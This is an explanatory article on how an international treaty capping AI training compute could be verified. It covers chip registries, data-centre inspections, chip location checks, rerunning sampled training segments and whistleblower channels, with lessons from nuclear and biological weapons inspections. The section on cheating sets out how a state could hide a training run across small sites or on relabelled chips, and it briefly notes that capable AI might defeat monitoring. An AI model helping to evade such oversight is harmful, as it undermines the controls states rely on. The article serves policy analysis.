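The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would set a much lower limit. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a level DeepSeek's V3 had already exceeded in 2024, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so the draft relies on tracking nearly all advanced chips. It would also ban some research into more efficient training, which may be harder to enforce than any limit on hardware because a new method can be written down in a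 notebook.

### From the chip factory to the training run

Inspectors would need several methods, because each has gaps that the others can partly fill.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What secrets it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Registered chips that disappear | Chips sold earlier; secret factories | Who owns how many chips | Only in part, through export controls |
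| **Data-centre inspections** | Missing chips; unexpected equipment | Undeclared sites | Layout, security and perhaps customers | Not under any AI treaty |
| **Observing power and construction** | Large new sites | Small sites; what the chips are doing | Little that satellites don't already show | Yes |
| **Chip-based reporting** | A chip's location and perhaps its use | Older chips; chips that someone has altered | Location and type of work | Location checks do; usage records that rivals could trust do not |
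| **Checks on a declared run** | False claims about its size or content | Undeclared runs | Data, code and training methods | Only in small-scale research |
| **Protected channels for insiders** | Secret projects; false records | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the insider knows | Only in national laws |

Countries can start counting advanced AI chips at the factory because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and three companies make nearly all of the specialised memory the chips need. Each chip would get an identity number, and its owner would have to report selling, moving or scrapping it.

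The registry would have to be very accurate. If a country had 3 million H100s and inspectors could not account for 1% of them, the missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than 100 days. Estimates of chip smuggling suggest that gaps of this size are realistic. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for almost five such runs at once.

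Inspectors would then visit data centres to compare the chips with the registry. The draft treaty would station inspectors there permanently to measure power, heat and network traffic, and would require owners to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not check well enough. There is precedent for stationing inspectors in private businesses, since American meat inspectors already work inside slaughterhouses.

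It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A 23-megawatt training run would use only about 2% of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre, so a declared site may be the easiest place to hide such a run. Inspectors could look at how the chips communicate, because conventional training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires only small groups of chips to work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they could serve customers but not easily train a large model together.

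Governments can observe data centre construction from outside without anyone's permission. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public permits to follow large data centres, and estimates their power from their cooling equipment. But these methods would not reveal a small site in an ordinary warehouse, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres.

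Countries could also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software to check its chips' locations. In a 2023 paper Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that a developer could not later deny having trained it.

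A government with physical access to a chip may be able to alter it, and may also suspect foreign chips of spying. In July 2025 China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its chips. In a RAND report that year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered both security features built into chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. Both sides could inspect such a device before installing it, but nobody has yet shown that one can withstand tampering by a state.

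For a declared training run, the developer would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose random segments of the training, rerun each from the saved copy at its start, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Rerunning 299 random segments would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, using about 3% of the original computation. The results may not match exactly because chips round numbers differently, so inspectors would have to tolerate small discrepancies without letting developers use them to hide falsified training.

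These records also contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Even evaluators invited by a company can have trouble publishing such evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. Rival governments would be less willing to accept conclusions without evidence. Inspectors might therefore have to rerun the training in a sealed facility that neither side controls and take away only the result.

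Insiders can reveal what these methods miss. A treaty could let inspectors interview staff in private, forbid retaliation, and offer whistleblowers a home in another country. These measures would work poorly where the state treats such reports as treason. They may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people would need to know about a secret project.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

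In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors weigh the material, measure its radiation and compare the results with the country's records. They also use seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). For material that a country could quickly turn into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within a month.

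Checking an international limit is difficult even when it applies to material that inspectors can weigh. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors cannot rely on weighing alone.

AI capability is much harder to count than plutonium. Plutonium emits radiation, takes large and unusual facilities to produce, and cannot be copied, while a thief can copy a trained model onto a few storage drives. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about tenfold in 27 months. AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since both are specialised equipment that inspectors can count before anyone uses it to make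 something dangerous.

Nuclear inspectors have been better at catching false statements about declared sites than at finding secret ones. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. That failure led the agency to seek wider powers to visit undeclared sites. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Detecting North Korea's false claim did not stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006.

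The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Like biological laboratories, AI data centres have many lawful uses, so the existence of one does not prove that a country is breaking a limit.

### Could a country cheat anyway?

A country might hide a training run by spreading it across many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would be some 1,700 times larger. But a government, with far more resources than a start-up, could divide 11,600 Blackwell chips among 50 sites, each with about 230 chips and half a megawatt of power, and satellites would probably not detect the sites.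 The government would still have to obtain the chips, so a good chip registry could expose the run. A registry would be much less useful against a country that had stockpiled chips before signing.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than earlier stages of training, because the chips spend much of their time running separate attempts at tasks. A country could train a base model within the limit, then improve it on chips that were supposedly serving customers. Letting a finished model reason for longer can also improve its performance without more training. A treaty would therefore have to account for most of the work on large clusters, however their owners labeled it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build monitoring that can withstand highly capable AI working for the other side.

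Verification can still be useful if it makes large violations slow and likely to be discovered. Suppose a country hides 3,000 Blackwell chips, and inspectors, satellites and informants together have a 10% chance of finding them each month. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 386 days, and the chance of discovery before it finished would be about 74%. If training became ten times more efficient, training an equally capable model would take 39 days, and the chance of discovery would fall to about 12%. Verification could therefore deter large violations today, but it would weaken as training became more efficient unless monitoring improved or countries hid fewer chips.

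Lack of political will is a more immediate obstacle. The US government rejects global governance of AI, and the researchers who drafted the treaty accept that governments are not ready to adopt it. But governments can change their positions. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades, then agreed to them in a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors, later Russian ones, had the same right at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile's container to check that the missile inside was not a banned type, without seeing its whole design.

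Tools for checking a limit on AI will take years to develop and test, so governments would have to start work on them before agreeing on a limit. A registry of advanced chips is the most urgent, because a country could later hide any chip that its rivals had failed to record.
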